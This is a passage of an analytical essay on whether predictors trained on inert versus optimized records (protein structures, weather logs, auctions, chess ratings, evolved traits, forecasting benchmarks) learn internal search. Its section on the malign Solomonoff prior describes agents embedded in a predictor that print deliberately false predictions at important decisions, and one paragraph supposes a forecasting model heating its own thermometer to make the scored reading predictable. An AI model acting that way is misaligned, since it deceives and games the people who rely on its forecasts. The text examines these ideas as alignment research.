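The version of DeepMind's AlphaFold that entered a prediction contest in 2018 optimized explicitly. *Protein folding in the modern era* (2020) explains that it estimated the energy of a protein's possible shapes, then adjusted the shape by gradient descent to lower that estimate. In AlphaFold 2, a trained network produces the structure directly. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argued that this network had learned an energy function of its own. They use "energy" loosely, for a score that is best near the protein's real structure. They hypothesize that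 AlphaFold 2 first uses data on related proteins to get close to the best-scoring structure, and that its later layers then act as an "unrolled optimizer", improving the structure a bit at a time.

Data on related proteins help AlphaFold because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one creates pressure for a matching mutation in the other. AlphaFold's main clue to the result of folding, an inert process, is therefore a pattern left by natural selection, which is an optimizing process.

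Roney and Ovchinnikov removed this clue. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and a candidate structure, which could be nearly right or badly wrong, and checked whether its confidence matched the candidate's accuracy. Across 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, the average rank correlation was 0.925, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The energy function of Rosetta, a physics-based program, reached 0.760, and a neural network built for the task reached 0.831. AlphaFold could recognize a good structure but couldn't find one when it had neither a candidate nor related proteins to go on. The structures it produced then averaged 0.408 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

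An optimizer has to search for candidates as well as score them. Roney and Ovchinnikov had to add a wider search themselves. They had a second copy of AlphaFold propose structures, and adjusted that copy's input to raise the first copy's confidence. This clearly improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins. The idea that the later layers act as an unrolled optimizer remains a plausible guess.

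An energy function is also less to find in a model than it sounds. Sarma, Truscott and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Extract Physics-like Energies from Generative Protein Diffusion Models?*, start from the standard formula in physics for how probable each state *x* of a system is at a fixed temperature:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z}.$$

Here *E* is the energy, *β* depends on the temperature, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the formula turns any set of probabilities into energies, because *E* is −log *p* apart from a scale factor and an added constant. Even a table of how often it rains in March has an energy function. A model's energies are more interesting if they resemble physical ones. Sarma and colleagues extracted the energies from a model that predicts how two proteins fit together. Where the model's predictions succeeded, the energy was lowest near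 the real arrangement. In 6 of 25 cases, the extracted energies ranked candidate arrangements at least about as well as Rosetta's.

Other tests suggest that AlphaFold has learned rather little physics. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 proteins that can each fold into two quite different shapes. Both shapes were probably in the training data, but more than 280,000 predictions included both for only 32 of the proteins. AlphaFold succeeded with one of seven other shape-switching proteins that weren't in the training data. When the two shapes differed in energy, AlphaFold 2 favored the lower-energy one half the time, no better than chance. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025)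 followed this up with a version of the network trained on fewer structures.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to disrupt the structure. With 40 percent of the chain replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted roughly the original shape for the average single-chain protein. ESMFold, which does not rely on related sequences, changed its predictions after far fewer replacements. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* similarly found that models that predict where a small molecule attaches to a protein often left the molecule in its usual pocket, even after the researchers had altered the pocket so that the molecule should no longer fit.

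Feldman and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold relies on memorized structures. They may be right, but simple memorization doesn't explain very well why AlphaFold 3 ignored the mutations just as much in proteins unlike any in its training data. AlphaFold may instead have learned a scoring function that is accurate near natural proteins and inaccurate elsewhere. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, a study of one protein and its many binding partners, reaches a similar view. It finds evidence of a learned energy function that probably resembles nature's only near the minima.

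The dispute is mostly about whether AlphaFold's score is physically correct, but a network can descend a wrong score as well as a right one. Testing AlphaFold's outputs can't easily show whether its layers descend a score. If they do, AlphaFold is an example of internal search that arose in training on the results of an inert process, though natural selection and an architecture designed for proteins helped a lot. The search would be for the shape of a molecule, and the argument gives no reason to think the model would choose its outputs for their effects.

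### Estimating a hidden cause

A much more ordinary kind of optimization comes up whenever a predictor has to work from noisy data. Suppose the harbor station logs 8.1, 8.8, 9.9 and 10.4 °C at 8, 9, 10 and 11 a.m. The temperature is rising at a steady rate, but small errors in the readings obscure it. Estimating that rate helps to predict the noon reading.

Let *h* be the number of hours since 8 o'clock, and let the true temperature be *a* + *bh*. If the errors follow a bell curve with spread *σ*, the log loss of the readings under a given line is, apart from a constant,

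$$\sum_{h=0}^{3} \frac{(T_h - a - bh)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The line that makes the readings most probable therefore has the smallest squared error. Here *a* = 8.1 and *b* = 0.8, so the forecast for noon is 8.1 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.3 °C, compared with the 11.4 °C the station recorded.

A model could find this line by starting with a guess and improving it step by step, as the small transformers of von Oswald and colleagues seem to do with their number sequences. But for four hourly readings there is again a shortcut. The best-fitting line always gives a noon forecast equal to the 11 o'clock reading, plus half the 10 o'clock reading, minus half the 8 o'clock reading:

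$$10.4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(9.9) - \tfrac{1}{2}(8.1) = 11.3.$$

The 9 o'clock reading drops out entirely, and a model that has learned these weights never has to fit a line.

The shortcut fails if the log has a gap or an extra reading, because the weights change. Straight lines have a general formula that covers those cases too. When the trend is curved in an unknown way, or the thermometer sometimes sticks, there is often no exact formula, and step-by-step fitting becomes more attractive. The best forecast averages the forecasts of all plausible lines, weighted by probability, rather than relying on the single best line. Averaging isn't optimizing, but when there are too many possibilities to average over, statisticians often search for a simpler set of weights that approximates the right ones, and that search is an optimization.

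Predicting nearly any text involves estimating some hidden cause. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares a language model's training text to pictures from a camera pointed at the world. To predict the next picture, the model has to infer what is out of view. If it reads that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it should infer that the treasure was already there yesterday. At an auction, the hidden cause might be how many people in the room collect old desks.

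So this argument supports internal fitting for both kinds of record. A long weather log may even push harder toward it than an auction catalog, because each reading is evidence about the same trend, whereas the price of a desk does little to help predict the price of the next lot.

### Deciding what to compute or investigate

In the "Impure Predictors" section of *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a system built only to predict will have to plan. They use *steering* to mean choosing actions that lead to some outcome. Two systems that get better at prediction will tend to agree because prediction has a single standard of success, which steering lacks, so two equally good generals can want opposite things.

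Yudkowsky and Soares think predicting well requires steering. To predict part of the physical world, someone may first have to discover the equations that govern it. That means designing an experiment, and perhaps realizing halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets. They also count deciding what to think about, and in which order, as steering. Their examples come from physics, so their argument, if correct, also applies to predicting inert records.

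The part about experiments applies only to a model that can act. A predictor training on stored text can't get another reading from the harbor station. If developers give a model internet access and reward it for accurate forecasts of the noon temperature, it might learn to look up a nearby station, which is harmless. If it can also control a heater next to the thermometer, it might learn to use the heater to make the reading easy to predict. That model would have a goal of its own in the strongest sense. This could happen even though nothing in the weather optimizes, because the model's actions can change what it will later be scored on.

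*Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a similar distinction by assuming that a pure predictor is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never picks an early output to make later ones easier. Such a predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. The paper lists separately the possibility that a language model might be an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy. Training on stored text doesn't push a model toward maximizing long-run accuracy any more than toward other goals of its own.

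Deciding what to think about matters even for a model that only reads. While reading "Harbour station, 14 March", for instance, the model can work out a typical temperature for the season and use it later to predict the recorded temperature. But training can make it a fixed habit to work out the season after every date. The model would be searching only if it compared several possible calculations and picked the most promising, and that comparison would take up layers it could have used to do one of the calculations.

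A model can make this comparison more easily when it writes out its reasoning before it answers. It can try one approach, drop it if it isn't working, and switch to another, like the person who needs stronger magnets. This is internal search over ways of thinking, and it could help as much with a question about the weather as with one about an auction. However, a model writing its own notes is no longer just predicting a fixed record, and developers usually train this skill separately by rewarding good answers.

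### Programs with inhabitants

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an argument that would apply to any data at all. Mark Xu set it out in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It concerns an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program. Before seeing any data, the predictor gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program of 100 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 110 bits. The probability of some data *x* is the total weight of the programs *p* that print it:

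$$P(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}.$$

These weights are called the *Solomonoff prior*, or universal prior. To predict the next item in a log, the predictor keeps only the programs that have printed the log correctly so far, then adds up the weights of the programs that print each possible next item.

Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so a short program that takes a billion years to print the noon temperature gets more weight than a slightly longer one that prints it immediately. Some very indirect programs therefore matter, and the argument builds on them.

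1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough, including a rule for which part of the universe to print.
2. These beings discover that their universe has simple laws. They infer that predictors in other universes may be giving weight to what happens in theirs.
3. They work out which part of their universe the program prints, and they use it to print accurate predictions of data from another universe, such as ours.
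4. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they print a false one that gets them something they want.

The obvious alternative is a program that simulates our own universe and prints the harbor thermometer's readings. But that program must specify which object in the universe to read, which takes many bits. The beings can save some of those bits by concentrating on data that matter to someone's decisions. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. They could then give those cases a billion to a trillion times more weight, an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

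Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that just predicts well. The program contains the laws of a universe whose inhabitants come up with the plan, so the program itself needs no instruction to cheat.

If this is right, the source of a record makes no difference, and a model could acquire agents with goals of their own by learning from thermometer readings. But the argument needs a lot to be true, and Cole Wyeth lists many of the conditions in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). The other universe has to be simple, and it has to produce intelligent life fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment in its history may take too many bits. The beings have to care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. If several such civilizations exist, they may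 also have to coordinate. Wyeth had been skeptical but came to think the argument has no obvious logical flaw, partly because the idealized predictor doesn't take into account that it must be running somewhere in the world. Wyeth still guesses the prior is probably not malign in practice.

Critics have focused on what the beings could know. In the discussion *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, one critic pointed out that the beings can't observe which part of their universe the program prints. If there are 3⁸⁰ equally likely rules for printing, guessing the right one takes about 127 bits, however clever the beings are. Christiano replied that they could control the output under many different rules at once. The rival program also needs bits to specify its printing rule, since very few rules read out one particular camera on Earth. The two sides didn't agree on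 whether the beings' guess or the rival program's rule takes more bits, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure this.

The post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) raises a different problem, which is that beings inside a program can't calculate the universal prior exactly, because no computer can, and they can't simulate anyone who does. They could only simulate people who use a practical substitute, which would favor fast programs over ones that have to simulate a universe before printing anything. So the beings might have influence only over a predictor they don't understand well enough to exploit. One reply was that rough knowledge can be enough, just as an expert on a government panel can guess which arguments will impress the government without simulating it.

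*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes two well-known problems with the prior. Nobody can compute it, and its weights depend on the choice of programming language. Commenters on Wyeth's post discussed a version that can be computed because it allows only programs below some length and running time. If one of the allowed programs predicts well and takes *K* bits to write, the mixture's total loss is at most about *K* bits more than that program's. *From SLT to AIT* derives a related bound for an idealized way of training neural networks.

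One commenter objected that such a bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. If *K* is 1,000, a program can assign the truth a one-in-a-million chance at a crucial moment and use up only 20 of the 1,000 bits. The objection seems correct, so good average predictions don't prove that a predictor is safe. But it doesn't show that the mixture contains the dangerous program.

### Could a trained network meet the conditions?

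The argument is weaker for a language model trained by gradient descent, partly because the idealized predictor has unlimited time to run every program, while a network has a fixed number of layers for each word. Any simple programs the network favors must therefore also be fast. It can't simulate billions of years of a universe's history to predict that "11.4" follows "Air temperature at noon:".

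The idealized predictor also starts with every program in its mixture and drops the ones that fail to predict the data. Training a network instead changes a single set of parameters gradually. A half-built civilization inside the network would not help it predict temperatures, so reachability, which already makes it hard to learn to look eight steps ahead, would be a far worse problem here.

Neural networks somewhat resemble the idealized predictor, because they tend to favor simple functions. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) proves that, for one kind of layered machine, adding layers moves the outputs toward the probabilities that the idealized predictor would give. But adding still more layers makes the outputs always true or always false. A preference for simple functions is also much weaker than a preference for short programs with unlimited running time.

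A milder version of the argument doesn't need other universes. An agent that wants to predict well and has time to think might find better methods than the training procedure would find directly. If so, a search for good predictors might select such an agent, and the agent might want accurate predictions only as a means to something else. Xu reports that Christiano expects roughly this problem in neural networks too. A review posted beneath Xu's essay argues that the danger extends to any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. Penalizing slow programs may not remove the danger. Hubinger has argued that even a fast program might work by searching for another program and running it, which would leave some room for an agent.

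This version of the argument is harder to dismiss for models much more capable than today's. It still requires training to favor the agent at every stage of the agent's development, including the early stages when it reasons badly. The agent could do very little to improve predictions of a log of harbor temperatures, because most of the error left after a good seasonal forecast is noise.

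## How far auctions, tournaments and evolved traits can be predicted without optimizing

Search is worth learning for a model only if the available shortcuts leave a lot of loss that search could remove. Economists, sports statisticians and biologists have predicted auctions, matches and evolved traits for decades, and their results show how accurately simple rules can predict them.

How predictable a record of an event is depends largely on which part of the event the writer records. An outcome can be predictable even when the steps toward it aren't, as with Carlsen's games. In another example, from Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a passenger riding to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn, but can predict that the car will reach the airport, wherever the trip starts.

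Yudkowsky finds this remarkable. One reader replied that pinball is just as predictable, because nobody can calculate the bounces but everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole. Another said the same of a thermostat, since you can predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. If they are right, final outcomes can be easy to predict whether or not the process producing them optimizes, and a predictor that has seen enough past outcomes may need little else to predict new ones.

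### Auction prices from a formula

In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. Bidding higher could only win you the item at a price above your value, and bidding lower could only lose you the item at a price below it. If everyone bids this way, the price equals the second-highest value among the bidders. An open auction like the one for lot 212 ends at about the same price, because the bidding stops when the bidder with the second-highest value drops out.

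Suppose there are *n* bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The *n* values cut the interval into *n* + 1 gaps, and by symmetry each gap has an average length of 1/(*n* + 1). The second-highest value has *n* − 1 gaps below it, so the expected price is

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

The expected price is 1/3 of the highest possible valuation for two bidders and 0.8 of it for nine. If nine people each value the oak desk at between nothing and £1,700, it should sell for £1,360 on average.

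When the winner pays their own bid instead, bidders face a harder choice, because a lower bid saves money but is more likely to lose. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy, each bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of their value. With nine bidders, the highest value averages 0.9, so the average price is 8/9 of that, which is again 0.8. A predictor can therefore get the average price right without knowing which kind of auction it was or how the bidders reasoned.

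Log loss depends on the whole forecast, not just its average. For nine bidders in the second-price auction, the probability density of a price *x* is 72*x*⁷(1 − *x*), which has a standard deviation of 0.12, or about £205 for the desk. Forecasting with this density instead of treating every price up to £1,700 as equally likely lowers the loss by about 1.15 bits per sale. The remaining uncertainty comes from the bidders' private values. If the catalogue contains no information about those values, this density is the best possible forecast, so searching over bids can't improve on it and *b*, as defined earlier, is zero.

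In real auctions, some bidders are dealers with a lot of money, some revise their own estimates when they see others bidding, and the seller may refuse to sell below a certain price. The formula will then be wrong, and a predictor would have to fit a better curve to past sales of similar furniture, which is the same sort of work as fitting one to past temperatures.

### Traders who pick prices at random

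Economists have also tested how much traders' reasoning matters. In a *continuous double auction*, buyers and sellers can call out prices at any time, and they trade whenever a bid meets an offer. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in such a market with programs that called out prices at random.

Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the design of Gode and Sunder's experiment. Each market had 12 traders. The experimenters gave every buyer a private value for each unit and every seller a private cost. The trading programs picked whole-number prices from 1 to 200, all equally likely, and never learned. Some could call any price, while others could not call a price at which they would lose money. Gode and Sunder compared the programs with graduate business students under five patterns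 of supply and demand.

They measured *allocative efficiency*, which is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest gain possible. If a buyer values a unit at 100 and a seller can supply it for 60, their trade adds 40 to the total at any price. The students and the constrained programs both reached nearly 99 percent. The unconstrained programs did worse, and their prices did not settle. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of these markets comes largely from the structure of the auction and not from the motivation or intelligence of the traders.

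That conclusion is too strong. Gjerstad and Shachat point out in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that no market could enforce the constraint, because the organizers don't know how much a buyer values the goods. The traders themselves turn down losing trades, which is a crude kind of optimizing in the sense used here, since they reject options that score below zero. The result also assumes that the programs can keep drawing new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this assumption and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for efficiency, and that learning by the traders helps a great deal.

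Still, a predictor of *total gains* in Gode and Sunder's markets could have ignored the students' strategies almost completely. Prices are harder to predict this way, because the average price among random traders can be far from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric, as Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough*. If many sellers each have a cost of 50 and only a few buyers each have a value of 150, competition among real sellers should push the price down to about 50. Random traders never undercut one another on purpose, so they will trade anywhere between 50 and 150, and their average price must be higher.

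Cliff and Bruten then gave the programs a simple learning rule. Each trader keeps a profit margin and raises or lowers it after seeing what others bid and accept. The rule involves nothing like planning, yet it brought prices significantly closer to those of human traders. Cliff and Bruten also found that basic probability theory is enough to predict how far off the random traders' average price will be, so there is no need to run the market.

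Gjerstad and Shachat found that, in the typical trading period, individual prices had a standard deviation of 8.53 among the constrained random programs and 1.70 among people. The figure was 1.74 for a model in which traders estimate the chance that others will accept an offer, then choose the offer with the highest expected gain.

If prices follow a bell curve and a predictor has the center right but assumes a standard deviation of 8.53 when the true one is 1.70, its spread is five times too wide, which adds about 1.6 bits of loss per trade. Modeling the traders as crude optimizers would recover those bits, but so would using the fact that in markets run by people, each price tends to be close to the one before. Once prices have settled, a predictor that repeats the last price with a narrow spread would gain almost nothing from modeling the traders.

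Random traders can account for some features of a large stock exchange. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested a model in which orders arrive at random against data from the London Stock Exchange. According to Ladley, the model explained 96 percent of the variance in the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and 76 percent of the variance in how fast prices wander. These are average features of trading, and the model doesn't forecast whether a share will rise tomorrow. Forecasters who model the traders also struggle to do this, because traders quickly act on any pattern they notice.

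### When equilibria are hard to find

Some auctions have no convenient formula for the outcome. Suppose an auction house allows bids on packages, and a dealer offers £1,500 for a desk and its matching chair. Another bidder offers £900 for the desk alone, and a third offers £700 for the chair. The house earns most by selling the desk and chair separately, for £1,600. With 30 lots there are more than a billion possible packages, and choosing the best set of compatible bids is an *NP-hard* problem, meaning that a fast method that worked in every case would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

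Working out how to bid can be just as hard. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that finding an equilibrium of a general game is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that most computer scientists doubt can all be solved quickly. In *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity* (2014), Cai and Papadimitriou showed that equilibria can be hard to compute when several second-price auctions run at once and some bidders care about combinations of items. The simple strategy described above is best in a single second-price auction, but it no longer works if the desk and chair are sold in separate auctions and a dealer wants the desk only with the chair.

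A predictor of such auctions may still not need a powerful optimizer. As in the game with the scrambled string, people can't compute the best moves, so the sale prices will reflect their rules of thumb.

The auction house's own choice is different, because a computer program searches for the best set of bids. If the record lists every bid before the winners, the predictor has all the information the program had, and the answer contains no noise. A rule such as "accept the highest price per lot first" will often be right. In the example, it accepts £900 for the desk and then £700 for the chair. But if the dealer had offered £1,700 for the pair (£850 per lot), the rule would still have accepted the £900 bid first and missed the better sale, which a search would have found.

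However, a model with a limited number of layers can't search through thousands of bids in one pass. Xu and colleagues found that even large models could look only a few steps ahead without writing anything down. In a very large package auction, the model would therefore have to rely on rules. The push toward search should be greatest in medium-sized auctions, which are too varied for rules to predict well but small enough for the model to search.

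### Match results from two numbers

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use. Each player has one number, and player A's expected score against player B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

If A has a rating of 2850 and B has 2750, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. In a sport without draws, that is the probability that A wins. In chess, where a draw counts as half a point, a predictor also needs to know how often such players draw.

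After the match, the system adjusts the ratings. With *S* equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A).$$

With *K* = 10, A gains 3.6 points for beating B and drops 6.4 for losing. This rule is a step of gradient descent on log loss, because the slope of the loss with respect to A's rating is proportional to *E* − *S*. A model that tracks each team's strength from a season's results would therefore be doing something close to internal fitting, without needing to simulate anyone playing. It might do the same with a series of temperatures.

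Ratings leave a lot of uncertainty about who will win. A well-calibrated 64 percent forecast has an average loss of 0.94 bits, barely better than the 1 bit for a coin toss. When the ratings differ by 400 points, the favorite's chance is 91 percent and the average loss falls to 0.44 bits. The important question is how much of the remaining loss a richer model could eliminate.

In tennis and football, detailed statistical models seem to add little to a simple rating based on past results. *Searching for the GOAT of tennis win prediction* (Kovalchik, 2016) compared 11 published forecasting models on 2,395 men's professional matches. An Elo-style rating system picked the winner about 70 percent of the time. It did better than regressions on many player statistics and models based on the chance of winning each point, but worse than a forecast based on bookmakers' odds. In English football, Hvattum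 and Arntzen (2010) also found that Elo ratings predicted results better than several other statistical methods but worse than the odds.

Bookmakers probably owe their advantage to extra information, such as who is injured, rather than to simulating the play. If the text mentions an injury, a predictor could use that information too, by lowering its estimate for the player. The results don't rule out a further gain from simulating matches in detail, but point-by-point models, which are a step in that direction, did worse than models that give each player a single number.

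### What natural selection leaves behind

Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females is a famous example of predicting a trait by asking what selection favors. Every animal born has one father and one mother. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, and together they produce 160 young. The males average eight young each and the females two, so a son will give his parents four times as many grandchildren as a daughter. Parents with an inherited tendency to have sons will leave more descendants, and sons will become more common until the advantage disappears at equal numbers. (More exactly, selection equalizes what parents spend on sons and on daughters.)

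Fisher had to reason about selection to explain the sex ratio, but a model can predict how many of 200 newborn deer are male using only the fact that about half usually are.

There is even a formula for some of the exceptions. In certain parasitic wasps, the offspring of a few mothers mate among themselves before the daughters leave, so brothers compete with each other for mates and extra sons are wasted. W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1967 that with *n* mothers, the best fraction of sons is

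$$\frac{n-1}{2n},$$

leaving aside a correction for inbreeding. That is a quarter for two mothers and 40 percent for five, and it approaches half as *n* grows. A lone mother should have only as many sons as her daughters need.

Assuming optimality can also give bad predictions. In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994), Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed testing whether selection alone explains a trait by checking whether a model that includes only selection fits the data quantitatively, not just in its trend. They also required that individuals not differ in ways that, according to the model, selection would have removed. Orzack's experiments with one of these wasps show why the second requirement matters. Mothers produced more sons when other mothers were present, as Hamilton's argument predicts, but genetically different strains responded differently, so they can't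 all have been at the optimum. A predictor would do better to start from the formula and learn each strain's deviation from it.

Chance is one reason for such deviations. A new mutation that raises an individual's expected number of offspring by 1 percent has only about a 2 percent chance of spreading through a large population, because it usually disappears while it is still rare. Another reason is history. The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx runs from the brain down to the chest, loops around an artery near the heart and goes back up the neck, a detour of several meters. Giraffes inherited this route from fishlike ancestors that had no neck. You could predict it correctly by looking at how the nerve runs in a horse or a dog, but not by searching for the best route.

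Artem Kaznatcheev's *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) shows that when genes interact in certain ways, the time a population needs to reach even a *local fitness peak*, where no single mutation would improve it, can grow exponentially with the number of genes. In the hardest cases this holds for any evolutionary process, provided that a standard conjecture in computer science is true. Such a population could keep improving for as long as it exists without ever reaching a peak, though biologists often assume that populations reach at least a local one.

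We don't know how often natural populations are in this situation. If it is common, evolved traits resemble bids in an auction too complicated for the bidders to solve. In both cases, the optimizing process didn't find the answer an ideal optimizer would, so a predictor that computed that answer would predict the wrong outcome.

Protein language models are a direct test of what a predictor learns from evolved material. Researchers hide some of the amino acids in millions of natural protein sequences and train a model to fill them in. The training data doesn't include what the proteins do, but the probabilities the model assigns to mutations correlate moderately well with the mutations' effects measured in the laboratory. The model might therefore seem to have learned what natural selection selected for.

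In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024), Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues tested whether a model called ESM-2 predicts which parts of a protein touch by learning how whole chains fold or by something simpler. If it had learned folding, it should need to see most of the chain, but in many cases it needed only the short stretches around the two parts. They concluded that the model stores statistics about pairs of motifs, which are short patterns that tend to occur together in related proteins. On that account, the model looks up a familiar pair instead of searching for the best fold.

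There is also a mathematical reason not to equate probability with fitness. An amino acid may be common because it works well, or because many of the sequenced species inherited it from the same ancestor. Weinstein, Amin and colleagues proved in *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* (2022) that these explanations can't be distinguished from sequences alone. They also found that a perfect predictor of natural sequences would estimate fitness worse than existing models do, because it would also reproduce the effects of shared ancestry. Lowering a model's log loss therefore doesn't always improve its estimate of what the optimizing process was selecting for.

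### Forecasting questions by source

Ideally, someone would score the same models separately on weather, prices and sport. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes close to allowing this. It is a continually updated test in which people and AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. Five of its nine question sources are datasets, which include share prices, counts of protests and chess players' Elo ratings. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also mentions temperature readings. The other four sources are forecasting platforms, where people have already put a probability on each event.

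The leaderboards give one score for all dataset questions and another for all "market" questions, which come from the forecasting platforms, but they don't give a score for each source. Share prices and temperatures both count as dataset questions, so the published scores don't separate optimizing processes from inert ones. The organizers release the individual forecasts, so someone could calculate a score for each source.

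A low score on questions about whether a chess player's rating will rise by a certain date would reveal little about whether search helps. If the ratings are accurate, the expected change is zero. In the example above, A has a 64 percent chance of gaining 3.6 points and a 36 percent chance of losing 6.4, which cancel out. The question can therefore be close to unpredictable even for a forecaster who understands chess perfectly. By contrast, the season alone is a good predictor of whether a city will be warmer in three months.

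Overall, language models have quickly gained on *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Karger and colleagues used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In 2024, superforecasters scored 0.118 on dataset questions and 0.074 on market questions, while the best language model overall scored 0.138 and 0.107. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that 17 entries in its preliminary table ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. A system from Cassi AI also became the first to rank above them on market questions.

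One known weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this, although the company has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts. A more important weakness here is that the leading systems do more than plain prediction. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, so its success is little evidence of what happens inside a model as it predicts the next word.

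Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters see the platform's own probability when they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 420,000 forecasts, compared 527 entries with the probability they were shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than copying it would have done, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons.

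Dominus also compared the organizers' own test models with and without the platform's probability. A perfect score is 100, and always answering 50 percent scores 50.

| Forecast | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Test models, without the platform's probability | 51.5 |
| Test models, with it | 68.1 |
| Copying the platform's probability | 70.9 |

The single number from the platform helped these models far more than anything they worked out for themselves. That number already combines the research and judgment of many people. A predictor reading about an auction often has similar help, because the catalogue may give an expert's estimate or last year's price for a similar desk. Others have already done the optimizing, and the model can use the result without repeating the work.

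### Where shortcuts run out

Search can improve a prediction only if the text includes what the optimizer knew when it chose, such as the other bids or the position on the board, and describes the choice in some detail. This is true even when the optimizer chooses well and the situations are too varied for stored rules to cover.

The level of detail in a log can matter a lot. Suppose a delivery company uses a program to plan the shortest round trip for each van, and its log lists the positions of six stops followed by the order in which the van visited them. There are 720 possible orders, so a blind guess loses about 9.5 bits. If going to the nearest remaining stop gives the right order half the time, a predictor using that rule loses about 5.7 bits on average. A predictor that finds the shortest loop only has to guess the direction, which loses 1 bit.

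Now suppose the log gives only the total distance. For a large number *n* of stops scattered at random over an area *A*, the shortest round trip has a length of about

$$0.71\sqrt{nA}.$$

With 1,000 stops in 50 square kilometers, the estimated route length is about 160 kilometers. Planning this route was much harder for the same program than planning one with six stops, but the predictor can approximate its length using a square root.

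Records of strong chess games are more like the list of stops. The earlier moves determine the position, the next move is a specific choice, and the player usually chose well. Some records of inert objects meet most of the same conditions. For example, a report that gives the position of every crate in a heap and then the force on each one contains the full problem followed by a detailed answer, although the crates made no choices.

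## What models trained on physical trajectories learn

Planets don't choose among options, so a record of their motion is a clear example of data that optimization didn't produce. Researchers have trained small transformers on simulated motion and examined their internals. Some of these models seem to optimize internally, but only in the weakest sense, internal fitting.

### A fit inside the network

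Von Oswald and colleagues used number sequences from three types of simulated system. In the simplest, a point in a space with several dimensions made the same rotation at every step, apart from a little noise, and the sequence listed its full position. In the second type, the sequence listed only part of the position. In the third, the rule for the next position was nonlinear. Each sequence had its own rule, which the model had to work out from the items so far.

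Take again the sequence 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, where each item is Φ times the one before. An attention layer lets each position in a sequence compare itself with earlier positions and take a weighted sum of what they hold. Suppose an earlier layer has already put each item next to its successor, which gives the pairs (2, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25). To predict what follows 0.25, the attention layer can then do this:

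1. Multiply the current item, 0.25, by the first number in each pair. This gives the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.
2. Add up the second numbers with those weights: 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.656.
3. Multiply by a step size of 0.1, which gives a prediction of 0.066.

One step of gradient descent gives exactly the same prediction. Starting from Φ = 0, it moves Φ to 0.2625, and 0.2625 × 0.25 is 0.066. In general,

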